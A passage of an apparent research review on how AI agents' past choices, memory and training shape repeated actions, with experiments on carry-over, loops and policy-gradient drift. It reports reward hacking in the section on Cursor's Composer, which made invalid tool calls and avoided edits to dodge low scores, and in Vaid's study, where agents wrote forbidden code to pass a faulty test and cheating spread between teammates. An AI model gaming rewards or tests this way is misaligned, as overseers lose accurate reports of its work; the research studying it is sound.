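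Agents can also be repetitive with no history. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to say whether an item matched one from a few steps earlier but couldn't see the earlier items, it answered "non-match" on 96.3 percent of trials. Its earlier answers can't have influenced the later ones, so this was a fixed preference.

### Actions saved for later sessions

Cao and colleagues cleared the agents' memory after every run, but many agents keep records between sessions. A typical record pairs a request with what the agent did in response. When a new request arrives, the software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the saved requests with the most similar numbers, and adds their records to the agent's context as examples. It may then save the new request and action as another record.

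Suppose the cloud buyer starts each order with a fresh context but first retrieves the four most similar records. If it has placed forty storage orders with supplier A, all four records it retrieves for the forty-first will still show A.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this process in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on computer networks. The more a new request resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the output retrieved with it. The researchers call this experience-following.

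The correlation alone is weak evidence of imitation, because similar requests often have similar correct answers. A better test kept the retrieved requests the same but replaced the agent's saved outputs with correct ones. The driving agent immediately did better. When the agent saved everything it did, the gap between the two versions widened as the test went on, so its mistakes seem to have led to further mistakes.

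The effect of memory depended heavily on what the agents saved. The figures are the percentage of tasks they completed correctly:

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Actions a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Actions that matched the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

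An agent that saves every action is like a person with a choice trace, since taking an action makes it more likely to be repeated, whatever the result. Saving only successful actions is closer to the law of effect. This is usually an improvement, but the cloud buyer can still develop an accidental preference. If A and B are equally good and the first few orders happen to go to A, the memory will contain several accurate records of success with A but no evidence that B would have done just as well.

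Xiong and colleagues measured whether agents got the right answer, so their results don't show how often an agent's past actions shape its later ones when several answers are equally good.

Deleting a record ends its direct influence, but the operator has to know which ones to delete. When researchers could check answers against the truth, deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the network agent's score from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model judged the results instead, the same policy lowered the score from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

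Deletion is harder if the agent also writes general lessons from its experience. Suppose the buyer notes that "A is the safest choice for storage". The note leads to more orders from A, which the buyer later uses as evidence for a new note. Deleting the first note leaves both the orders and the second note in place. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this process error reproduction.

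They tested whether agents did better if they wrote lessons for the current task and then discarded them. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, after which the researchers tested it on new tasks. Discarding the lessons gave better results in all four comparisons:

| Model and task | Lessons discarded | Lessons stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
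| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but weaker evidence that bad lessons produce more bad lessons. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons written from work done with a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could have made both the old and the new lessons look bad. As the researchers say, the association doesn't show that errors passed from one lesson to the next.

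Saved experience also has mixed effects on more capable models. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at or near the mid-2026 frontier on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. Experience from the same task usually helped, though it sometimes kept an agent refining a decent solution when a different approach would have been better.

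### Actions that change the weights

An agent's past actions can shape its policy through training. The agent acts, something scores the results, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The standard method is the policy gradient, and its simplest form can strengthen a preference even when the preferred action scores no higher than the alternatives.

Suppose the cloud buyer chooses between two suppliers and earns a reward of 1 for every order from either one. The policy gives each supplier a number called a logit, written z. The softmax rule turns these numbers into probabilities as before, with logits in place of values and b set to 1.

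After each order, the policy gradient moves the logits in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. Let s be the step size and R the reward. For the softmax rule, if the order went to A, the update is

new z_A = z_A + s × R × (1 - P(A))

new z_B = z_B - s × R × P(B)

If the order went to B, the same update applies with A and B swapped. With P(A) = 0.5, s = 0.5 and R = 1, an order from A raises z_A by 0.25 and lowers z_B by 0.25. This creates a gap of 0.5 between them, so P(A) rises from 0.50 to 0.62. A second order from A would raise it to 0.71, and a third to 0.76. The buyer would have received the same reward from B each time.

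These steps cancel out on average. With probability P(A), z_A rises by s(1 - P(A)), and with probability 1 - P(A) it falls by s × P(A). The expected change is

P(A) × s(1 - P(A)) - (1 - P(A)) × s × P(A) = 0

This update doesn't favour either supplier on average, unlike the choice-based learning rule, where a small lead tends to grow if choices follow values strictly enough. But in a single training run the logits wander, and eventually one supplier is well ahead. By this report's estimate, a run starting at 50 percent takes a little under 30 updates on average before one supplier's probability reaches 90 percent, and around 300 before it reaches 99 percent.

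After n orders in a row from A, the chance of an order from B is roughly 1/n, which shrinks slowly enough that, in theory, the agent will eventually order from B again. Some algorithms reduce this chance faster. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's committal rate, which describes how quickly the probability of the other actions would shrink if the same action came up every time. If this rate is high enough, an agent that repeats an inferior action for long enough can end up never trying the others again. In practice, training also stops at some point, and the agent keeps whatever preference it has by then.

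From then on, the preference is fixed, and every copy of the model shares it. To find out that the preference began by accident, the developer would have to repeat the training and see whether another run settled on B.

### Removing the accidental step

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, often the agent's expected reward, so that the update depends on R minus the baseline. If both suppliers always earn 1 and the baseline is 1, the difference is zero and the logits don't move. The policy changes only when an order does better or worse than expected.

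Changing the constant baseline doesn't alter the expected change in the logits, but it does affect individual runs. With a baseline of 2 in the same example, one order from A would lower P(A) from 0.50 to 0.38. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports that a low baseline makes an agent commit to the actions it happens to sample, while a high one makes it more likely to try others. In one of the paper's experiments, two baselines gave equally noisy updates, but the lower one quickly drove the policy to choose a single action, sometimes an inferior one.

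*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) develops this idea and suggests that baselines may help more by making agents less committal than by making the updates less noisy, the usual reason for using them.

Many developers of language models now use group-relative scoring, in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's score depends on how it compares with the others. In the version that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) analyses, the score is

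(reward - average reward in the group)/(standard deviation of rewards in the group)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt earns the same reward, every score is zero and the accidental step disappears.

Training can still reinforce A more than B when both have equal rewards, if some attempts fail. Suppose the buyer attempts an order eight times. Four attempts succeed with A, two succeed with B, and two fail because the buyer fills in the form incorrectly. With rewards of 1 for success and -1 for failure, each success scores about 0.58 and each failure about -1.73 after normalization within the group. A and B get the same score per successful order, but A has twice as many successes.

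If A, B and the faulty order each have their own logit, the update raises A's logit by twice as much as B's. With a step size of 0.5 and scores averaged over the group, the odds of choosing A over B rise from 2:1 to about 2.15:1. Both suppliers become more likely and the faulty order less likely, but the more common supplier gains more. On average this continues for as long as some attempts fail, so training can systematically reduce the variety of an agent's successful actions. This calculation is simplified, because a real language model's actions share weights and a change to one can affect the others.

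### Training with random rewards

Rewards can also differ by pure luck. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes tests in which each answer to a maths problem earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it is right. Group-relative scoring doesn't cancel these random rewards, because in most groups some attempts earn 1 and others 0, and training reinforces the ones that earned 1. Without further adjustment, these training updates again average out to zero, but a particular run can still drift.

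Developers use clipping to limit how much a training update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is a 20 percent relative increase, a token's probability can rise from 60 percent to 72 percent, but from 1 percent to only 1.2 percent. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards contain no information.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting evidence on whether training can reinforce a model's existing preferences. One group of researchers reported large gains on maths problems when they trained Qwen-Math models with random rewards. A possible explanation was that clipping strengthened methods that the models already preferred and that happened to work. Other researchers attributed the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In their own experiments, random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes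 made the models worse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this area to data contamination. If a model has already seen the test problems, a higher score after training may reflect better recall of the answers.

So it isn't clear that random rewards reliably strengthen existing preferences in language models. Maths scores also measure this only indirectly. A more direct test would be to give the model several equally good actions, train it with equal or random rewards, and compare how often it chose each action before and after training.

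### Products that learn from use

Most of this training happens before release, but some products continue to learn from their users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two such products. In September 2025, it said its approach was unusual because most other providers trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers and released a new model only every few months.

The first product, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that it handled over 400 million requests a day and learned from which suggestions people accepted. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

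0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25 percent chance of success. Collecting the data for each update took 1.5 to 2 hours, including the time to release the new version. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Tab's rewards come from users, so its preferences can change for good reasons. But if a user would be equally happy with two suggestions, only the one Tab shows can earn the reward. Without a suitable baseline, Tab is then in the same situation as the buyer with two equally good suppliers.

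Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can change whole files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was using people's responses to update Composer's weights and could release a new version as often as every five hours. The updated version's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code than the earlier version's, and users sent it 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

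The training also produced two unwanted changes. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less and changed the reward to stop the decline.

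In both cases, the actions became more common because they earned better scores, even if the scores were flawed, so neither change was self-reinforcement. In a log, though, both would look like an agent becoming more attached to certain actions. Clearing the context or deleting saved records would not have reversed either change. The developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

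Cursor can release several versions of its Composer model in a day, so a single day's log may contain the choices of several policies. Pooling those choices could create a false sign of self-reinforcement, just as pooling the logs of different agents can.

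## Experiments that alter the record of an earlier choice

Shortening an agent's history removes what the agent observed as well as what it did, so we can't tell which of the two affected its later actions. A more precise experiment changes only the earlier choice and leaves the rest of the record alone. It measures the carry-over effect, which is the difference in the chance of an action when the record shows that action as chosen earlier and when it shows another:

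carry-over effect = P(A, if the record shows A) - P(A, if the record shows B)

Suppose the cloud buyer is about to place its forty-first order. The operator makes two copies of it, gives one a record of forty orders with A and the other a record of forty orders with B, and runs each copy 100 times. If the first copy orders from A 90 times and the second 30 times, the carry-over effect is the difference between the two rates, 0.6. Chance would move this figure by about 0.05. If the agent's preference were fixed, both copies would order from A equally often and the effect would be zero, however strong the preference was. The two records have to match in every other way. If A's deliveries were on time in one record and B's were late in the other, the agent would have a good reason to treat the suppliers differently.

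A language model with fixed weights has no record of an earlier choice except what is in its context, so an experimenter can rerun a decision with that choice hidden, changed or credited to someone else. Psychologists can assign people a first choice or mislead them about what they picked, but they can't erase the memory of a choice and have the same person decide again from the same starting point.

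A false record of an earlier choice therefore has the same effect as a true one with the same wording. If two contexts contain exactly the same text, the model gives each possible next action the same probability, whether or not it made the choices in the text. So a choice can count as the model's own only if the text marks it that way.

### Hiding an answer or crediting it to another model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. After the model answered, a second message gave it advice attributed to another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed with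 the model, disagreed or gave no answer. The model then gave a final answer. In half the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. These averages combine very different situations:

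| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed | close to 0% | 0% |

The 12 percent is this report's estimate from the other figures. The condition without advice gives the cleanest comparison, because the model received no new information about the city between its two answers. Its choices were partly random, so it sometimes gave a different second answer when the first was hidden, but it never did when the first was visible.

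The model also became more confident. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options. Without advice and with the first answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right on average. Showing the first answer made it too confident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test whether the model had copied the answer it saw without reading the question again, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes put the wrong answer in its record. The model dropped the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and the right one 8.8 percent of the time, so it was still reading the question.

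The model ended up with the right answer 91.2 percent of the time when its record showed the right answer, and 74.5 percent of the time when it showed the wrong one. The difference gives a direct estimate of the carry-over effect, about 17 percentage points, on a question that the researchers chose because the model could answer it perfectly. But the test rules out blind copying only when the answer is obvious. A model that has to guess the latitude of an obscure town has much less reason to overrule its record.

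Another possibility was that models trust text in their context more than facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers made up some cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so the context held all the necessary information. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (17.2 percent of the time) than when it could not (33.2 percent).

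In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The model changed the answer 31.3 percent of the time when it was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was shown, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if it believes the answer is its own.

If the model were using the first answer as evidence, we would expect it to be influenced more by another model's answer, which is at least a second opinion, than by its own, which contains nothing it didn't already know. Another model's answer had no effect here, which is also slightly odd because agreement from the adviser almost eliminated changes of mind in the main experiment. The adviser's answers may have been more persuasive because they came with a stated accuracy.

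Showing the first answer also reduced changes of mind in GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models now well behind the frontier. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, which prevented further analysis.

Despite carry-over, the models could still be persuaded to change their answers. When Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, it gave up that answer 39.2 percent of the time. When the answer was hidden, disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it would have lowered an ideal reasoner's. An agent may therefore repeat a choice without good reason, then abandon it when given a fairly weak reason to change.

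### Crediting a search to the agent

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, used a benchmark called IBIS to test a task closer to an agent's usual work than choosing between two latitudes. The model has a question to research and sees a page of Google results. It can visit one of the results or search again with a different query. In 245 cases, three people independently judged the results irrelevant, so the model should search again.

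The researchers presented the same search results in two ways. In "Agentic Mode", the record showed the model making the search and receiving the results. In "Observer Mode", the results were part of the user's message, and the record showed no search by the model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model correctly searched again. It also includes a third layout, "Direct Mode", in which the model judged the results using a separate prompt that left out its earlier actions.

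| Model | Shown as the model's own search | Shown as outside information | Separate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8 | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1 | 87.4 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 62.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.1 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4 | 59.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 25.3 | 71.8 |

All six models did 14 to 39 percentage points worse when the search appeared to be their own. Zhang and colleagues call this inertia bias and say that models become less objective about the results of their own actions. None of the models made these searches during the test, since Qwen3-Max had written the queries when the researchers built the benchmark. If the explanation is right, a record that presents a search as the model's own is enough to make the model less objective about the results.

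The layout of the messages could also explain the gap. In Observer Mode, the model hasn't searched yet, and an agent with a question to research would naturally start by searching, which is the right answer in these 245 cases. In Agentic Mode, the model has just searched, and the usual next step is to open one of the results. A model could follow both patterns even if its choice didn't depend on who ran the earlier search.

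The benchmark also has 209 cases in which visiting a page was the right decision. Models visited the page in 95 to 100 percent of these cases when the search appeared to be their own, and in 86 to 97 percent when it didn't. So they visited pages more often in Agentic Mode whether or not the pages were useful.

A standard measure called d′ can separate a general readiness to visit pages from the ability to tell useful results from useless ones:

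d′ = z(share of useful results visited) - z(share of useless results visited)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and a higher d′ means better judgement. By this report's calculation, which assumes that the model always either searched again or visited a page, d′ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 2.4 in both modes. For GPT-4.1, it is 1.2 when the search appears to be the model's own and 1.3 when it doesn't. The difference is larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1.6 and 2.1 respectively. Claude and GPT-4.1 were therefore about as good at recognising useless results in both modes, but they were more inclined to click when the search appeared to be their own.

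The separate prompt's results are another reason to suspect that layout affects the scores. This prompt hides the model's earlier actions, as Observer Mode does, so the two should give similar scores if only ownership mattered. But GPT-4o's score rose from 25.3 to 71.8 percent, a larger change than any of the gaps attributed to ownership. Claude's score fell by 12 points and Gemini's by 16.

Zhang and colleagues found that features of the search results, such as snippet length, couldn't predict which cases a model would get right in only one mode. But the search results were identical in both modes, so this check doesn't test whether the layout mattered. A better comparison would keep the search call in the record and add a note that another agent had made it, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers.

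Even if ownership caused the whole gap, the benchmark would measure something slightly different from repetition, because a model that persists with a bad search takes a new action by visiting a page. The nearest equivalent for the cloud buyer would be to ask for quotes from A, receive poor ones and sign a contract anyway.

The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on similar decisions, rewarding it for the right next step. After training, its scores in the two modes differed by less than 2 points (66.9 and 68.6 percent). Training can therefore remove most of the difference, whatever causes it.

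### Telling a model that it has a choice

Writing an essay in favour of a view can shift a person's opinion towards it, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same was true of GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated statistical topic. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions, and it rated Putin on four questions.

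In the main experiment, which had 900 conversations, half of the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The other half told it that it could choose freely, but added that one kind of essay would be more useful to the researchers. The ratings are in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
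| Unrelated topic | -0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | -0.91 | -1.08 |

The gap between the favourable and unfavourable essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o followed orders and 2.32 when it supposedly chose. The extra effect of choice was statistically significant, and Lehr and colleagues take it as a sign that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self. But about three quarters of the gap was there without any choice, whereas people usually change their views little, if at all, when ordered to write an essay.

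The researchers also note that the effects were far larger than in human studies. I think this comparison is misleading because an effect size is the difference between groups divided by the variation within them. One model answering the same questions 150 times will vary less than 150 different people, so the same shift in opinion gives a larger effect size.

The "choice" was only a difference in the wording of the prompt. This wording was still in the context when GPT-4o gave its ratings, so it might have influenced them in ways unrelated to choosing. To check whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the essays. Accounting for Claude 3.5's ratings barely reduced the effect. A stricter test would take one finished essay and change only the instruction above it from an order to an invitation.

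Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that everything in a model's context influences its answers, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first of the two studies three times, and in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings shifted in the essay's direction either way. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues rejected the criticism and presented new data that they say invalidate it. They also said they had never claimed that the model was sentient.

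The reruns are good evidence that an essay can change a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. They don't explain why the effect was larger when GPT-4o had a choice, because the first study offered a choice in every conversation. Cummins and colleagues explain that result with the more general point that small changes in wording can have large and unexpected effects on language models. This is plausible, but confirming it would require the test with a fixed essay.

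Cummins and colleagues also say that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, which seems too strong. Chat software labels every message with its author, and those labels are part of the text the model reads. In the latitude experiment, crediting an answer to a different model removed the answer's effect.

The two results are compatible given what each record contained. An essay contains arguments and a tone, which can influence the next answer regardless of who wrote it. A bare "b" shows little more than that someone chose it, so who chose it may matter much more. Similarly, a note explaining why supplier A is the best could influence any agent that reads it, while a plain list of orders might influence only the agent that appears to have placed them.

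### Records that prevent repetition

In the experiments described so far, showing a model its earlier choice made it more likely to stick to that choice. In *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which studies loops, the record made repetition less likely. A loop is a repeated tool call with identical arguments that returns an observation the agent already has. For example, one agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, found one, did not mark it as visited and then ran the same search twice more, with the same result each time.

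Most of the experiments used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. The researchers took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act and ran the model from each point with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it.

This isn't quite a carry-over effect, because the comparison is between a record of the action and no record, rather than between records of two different actions. But it shows how misleading a log can be. An operator who saw an agent repeatedly make the same choice might conclude that it had become attached to that choice, when the agent may be reaching the same answer each time without knowing that it has made the decision before.

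A further experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers took 150 points at which the agent had looped and varied what it could see. Before the agent had ever made the call, it chose it 73.7 percent of the time. With the full history up to the loop, it chose the call 16.5 percent of the time, and this rose to 53.3 percent when only the record of the earlier call was missing. So the agent leaned towards this action from the start, and the record held it back. When the record disappeared, most of the original leaning returned. (These were points where the agent had already gone wrong once, so the rates are higher than they would be for a typical step.)

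A note saying that the agent had proposed the call but not made it had no effect on the call rate, which was 73.9 percent. When the note also gave the result the call would return, the rate fell to 29.0 percent, apparently because the agent already had the information.

Another set of 150 loops tested how much the wording of the record matters:

| What the record contained | Repeated the call |
|---|---|
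| The original call and result | 15.3% |
| One line saying that the agent had made the call, with its result | 17.6% |
| The same line inside a summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent had made the call | 18.9% |
| Nothing about the call | 43.3% |

Unlike in the latitude experiment, crediting the call to the agent in the record made little difference here. The agent needed the result, which was nearly as useful when the record didn't state who had obtained it.

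Forgetting is a practical problem because agents often can't keep their full history. When the history gets too long, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary. In most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, this made loops more common. The figures are the percentage of tasks with at least one loop:

| Model | Full history | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
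| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 47.1 |

For Gemini, the second column includes only runs long enough to need a summary. Among the more capable models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least often with its full history but had the largest relative increase, by a factor of 2.9.

Suppose the cloud buyer orders storage from A on Monday, and its software then omits the order when it summarises the history. On Tuesday, the buyer sees that the company needs storage and orders from A again. The log shows two orders in a row with A, but the first didn't make the second more likely by strengthening a preference. The operator can fix this by restoring the missing record. If carry-over had caused the repeat order, the operator would need to remove the record instead.

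### Loops that forgetting doesn't explain

Forgetting can't explain every loop, because Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0 percent of tasks when it had its full history. With a summarised history, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word in 25.2 percent of tasks. Summaries that listed every action the agent had tried didn't help. One such format led to loops in 62.7 percent of tasks, compared with 57.3 percent for an ordinary summary, although this difference could easily be chance.

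The researchers also tried software that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3 percent of tasks, the agent proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the software (69.8 percent).

These remaining repeats were concentrated in certain tasks. With the full history, 6.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's actions were repeats, and a task took about 12 steps. If every step carried the same risk, over half of the tasks would contain a repeat, but only about 29 percent did. One repeat could make another more likely, as in the maze experiment where an agent continued a useless pattern of moves. But some tasks could also be more confusing than others, which is the problem of mixed populations again.

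In a small experiment, *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) changed the reported results of an agent's actions instead of removing them. GPT-4o had up to 20 steps to solve a simulated puzzle with four moving parts, some of which blocked others. After each move, the software had a set probability of reporting the opposite of what the move had done. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3 percent of trials when the reports were accurate. When 40 percent of them were false, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, although we would expect false reports to make the puzzle harder.

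Repeated sequences of three or more moves were less common with false reports than with accurate ones, by about 26 percent at the best noise level. An agent that receives the same report after the same moves may keep responding in the same way, and a false report can break the pattern by changing the situation the agent sees. Zenkri and Brock describe this only as a plausible mechanism. Each noise level had just 30 trials, and the fact that success rose as repetition fell doesn't prove that one caused the other.

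Training the model against looping reduced loops more than changing the record did. Chen and colleagues took cases in which Qwen3-8B had repeated a call and later done something different, and trained it to prefer the later action. In tasks with summarised histories, loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent. The trained model was also less likely to repeat a call when the record of it was missing (15.0 percent against 43.3 percent). Training seems to have made the model generally less likely to take the actions it used to loop on, as well as better at using its history. The share of tasks it solved barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 percent.

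### When another choice is needed

The record encouraged repetition in one experiment and prevented it in the other, probably mainly because repeating meant something different in each. In the latitude test, the model had to answer again, and nothing in the record was a reason to change its answer. In CodeGym, repeating a call was useless because the agent already had the result. A record can therefore make repetition more likely by acting as a precedent, or less likely by showing that a job is finished. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the task calls for another action.

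In some cases in the loop experiments, repeating a call was reasonable because it would now return a different result. The record reduced repetition from 64.8 to 51.7 percent in these cases, compared with a drop from 53.3 to 16.5 percent where another call was useless. Even though Qwen3-8B is a small model, it could therefore tell the two situations apart to some extent.

An operator who wants to measure carry-over in the cloud buyer should test the agent when a new order is due, because an order placed yesterday might make another one unnecessary. If the company needs fresh storage every month, last month's order doesn't cause this problem. The operator should also replace supplier A with B in the record instead of deleting the orders. Deleting them would remove facts such as how much storage the company already has, and that alone could change the agent's behaviour.

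### Choices made by other agents

Crediting an agent's past orders to another agent may not stop them from influencing its later choices, because recent work on teams suggests that agents may also be influenced by each other's choices. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Agents in teams could read a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted.

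Vaid concludes that cheating can spread between such agents. Some of this could be learning from success, since an accepted cheat shows that cheating can work. A teammate's code also shows how to cheat, so like the essays about Putin, it contains much more than the fact that someone made a choice.

The study also shows how easily a change in wording can be mistaken for the effect of a record. In an early experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone and 33 percent cheated in the first round of teamwork. The shared file was still empty then, so teammates' cheating couldn't have caused the increase. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated.

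Evidence that cheating spreads doesn't directly contradict the latitude experiment. Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested a much older and smaller model, and the answers they attributed to it were single letters. Agents built to work in teams may also have better reasons to pay attention to what their teammates do. Still, the evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a current agent will ignore a choice just because another agent made it.

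Suppose a company has ten purchasing agents that share an order history. If one agent chooses supplier A a few times by chance, the others may start to follow it, and each agent's choices will become more consistent. The operator could show an agent the same list of orders twice, credited once to the agent itself and once to another agent, and compare its choices with those it makes when the list shows supplier B. If the agent follows the list regardless of who is credited, clearing its personal memory will not remove the influence, because it can still read the shared history.

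## Fitting learning models to language models' choices

Researchers who can rerun an agent can measure the carry-over effect directly by changing the agent's record. If they have only a log of past choices, they can fit a learning model to it instead. To do this, they write down a rule with a few adjustable settings that could have produced the choices, then search for the settings that make the recorded choices most probable.

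A decision consistency score doesn't take into account how the choices turned out. A fitted model also uses the outcomes, and is meant to separate three causes of repetition. The agent may have learned that an option leads to good outcomes, it may almost always choose the option it values more even when the difference is small, or it may tend to repeat its choices regardless of the outcome.

The usual rule is the choice-trace model from earlier, with a separate weight for the trace:

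P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(Q_A - Q_B) - w(T_A - T_B)))

Q, T and b are the values, choice traces and inverse temperature defined earlier, and w sets the strength of the repetition bias. If w is zero, past choices have no direct effect, and if it is negative, the agent tends to switch.

Suppose the cloud buyer has just ordered from supplier A. If it values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, with b = 5 and w = 0, it has a 62 percent chance of ordering from A again. A buyer that ignores values (b = 0) but has w = 0.5 and a trace that covers only the last order is equally likely to do so. If the order from A failed, the first buyer, with a learning rate of 0.2, lowers its value for A to 0.48, and its chance of returning to A falls to 48 percent, while the second buyer's chance stays at 62 percent.

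A fit can therefore separate the effects of value and repetition only if the log contains some failures or some changes in what the options offer. Forty successful orders in a row from A provide almost no information for separating them, because a value term of 5 with no repetition bias gives each repeat order a probability of 99.3 percent, and so does a repetition term of 5 with no difference in value.

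The rule also needs a constant in the exponent if the agent might have a fixed preference for A. Without one, that preference can only appear in the fit as an effect of learning or repetition.

### Repetition that passes for biased learning

When researchers fit these models to people's choices, people often seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Modellers represent this with two learning rates, one for outcomes that are better than expected and one for those that are worse.

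Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones makes people repeat their choices. Suppose a supplier delivers half its orders on time, and a buyer scores each order 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. If the buyer's learning rates for good and bad outcomes are equal, its estimate of the supplier settles around 0.5. If the rates are 0.5 for good outcomes and 0.2 for bad ones, the estimate settles around 0.71. A buyer with these unequal rates that sees results only from the supplier it uses will therefore overrate that supplier and tend to stay with it.

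Repetition bias looks much the same in a log, although enough failures will drive a biased learner away and only strengthen a choice trace.

*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) builds on simulations that Katahira published in 2018 to explain how a fit can confuse a tendency to repeat choices with unequal learning from good and bad outcomes. Suppose a person often repeats a choice that has just failed. A model without a repetition term can fit this behavior only with a low learning rate for bad outcomes, as if failures hardly counted, even if the person learns equally from good and bad outcomes.

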